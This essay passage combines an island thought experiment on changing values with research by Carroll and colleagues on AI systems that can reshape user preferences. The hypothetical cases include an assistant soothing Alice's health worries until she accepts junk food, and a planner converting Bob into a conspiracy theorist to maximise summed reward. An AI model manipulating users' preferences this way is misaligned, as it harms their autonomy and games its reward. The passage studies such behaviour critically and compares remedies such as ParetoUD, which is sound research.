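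Idealization can still be useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can treat that as a mistake even though those versions disagree about much else. He suggests thinking of them as advisers and deciding for himself whether to take their advice. On the island, such advisers might all condemn a house where the nurses let sick children die, but they are less likely to agree about what parents owe their own children. An islander who spent a year in the houses before raising a child might reach a different view from her sister, who did the same things in the opposite order.

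### When an assistant can change what people want

These tests become a practical matter when someone has to write one for a machine to follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve if its own actions can change them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that aims at her eventual satisfaction may do best by easing her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food.

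Their model extends a standard way of describing step-by-step decisions. Each step involves a situation and the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can alter both. Each possible state of mind assigns a score to every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state of mind. As in the attitude table, possible states of mind are the rows and courses of action are the columns. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every state of mind that could come about. The islanders' choice is ambiguous in this sense.

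In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob originally never wants to see them, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to see them. He scores the first showing at −100 and each later one at 100, because by then he has changed. If the system adds up the score Bob gives each step at the time, the total is 0 after two showings and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead should convert him.

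Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average score is high enough after the change, a system that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Similarly, when the islanders gave each generation equal weight, counting one more contented generation was enough to make the switch the better choice.

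They compare eight rules that such a system could follow:

| Rule | Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each step, those the person has then | The system converts Bob |
| Final | Those she ends up with | The system can change her freely, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial | Those she starts with | The system holds her to them even if she would have outgrown them |
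| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on these, and may still push her away from them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still feed her clickbait |
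| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still change her |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

Several of these rules correspond to positions in the islanders' debate. The final rule uses only later values, and the initial rule uses only present values. The real-time rule resembles the diagonal comparison, but it applies to successive periods instead of alternative worlds. Proposals to follow an idealized self are versions of the privileged rule.

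Because the initial rule ignores Bob's future preferences, it gives the system no reason to make them easier to satisfy. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the rule requires the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he recovers. The rule can also change people. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being one. The initial rule requires the system to make him a poet and keep him at it, much as the second marble case leaves you with marbles you can't stand.

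Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table, ParetoUD. A plan passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to *every* set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the system should choose one that can't be made better according to some of those preferences without becoming worse according to others. The rule therefore allows the system to influence people, as a tutor or therapist does, when all their possible selves would accept the result.

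On the island, this rule rejects the switch because the new world does worse by present values. But if the common houses already existed, the rule would also reject a return to families, because families do worse by later values. It protects whichever arrangement counts as doing nothing. It also allows a change to be blocked because of states of mind that hardly anyone would respect. If some upbringing could produce people who hated medicine, the islanders couldn't use the rule to justify building a clinic. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is too cautious for many purposes. They think designers have to choose between favouring inaction and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

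We can't make those judgements from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same scores can make the influence look welcome. For example, the system might be leading Bob out of a cult, and Bob might dread each meeting until he had changed and then value every one. They also list as a limitation that the model has no direct way to record what a person wants her preferences to be. It would represent Gandhi's refusal only through his low score for the murders, and it couldn't directly represent someone's wish simply to remain the kind of person she is.

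More recent work has mostly tried to say which changes an AI system should respect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying the preferences people express isn't enough for a system to count as well behaved, since it could do that by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should mean "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". It then moves from a single user to a whole population and examines how closely systems should follow people's values when circumstances change and people differ. This is closer to the islanders' situation, because an assistant that influenced each voter only slightly could still decide the vote.

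*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in a person's moral judgements from ones that a system might ignore. If the person's later answers express a better-formed view, the system should follow them. If the answers changed because the person stopped considering all the information in front of them, it may be better to keep to the earlier ones. The designers therefore need to know what caused the change. Knowing the cause would help with an islander who voted for the houses because she was tired and had skipped half the report, but it would help much less with two careful islanders, one from each world, who had both read all of it.
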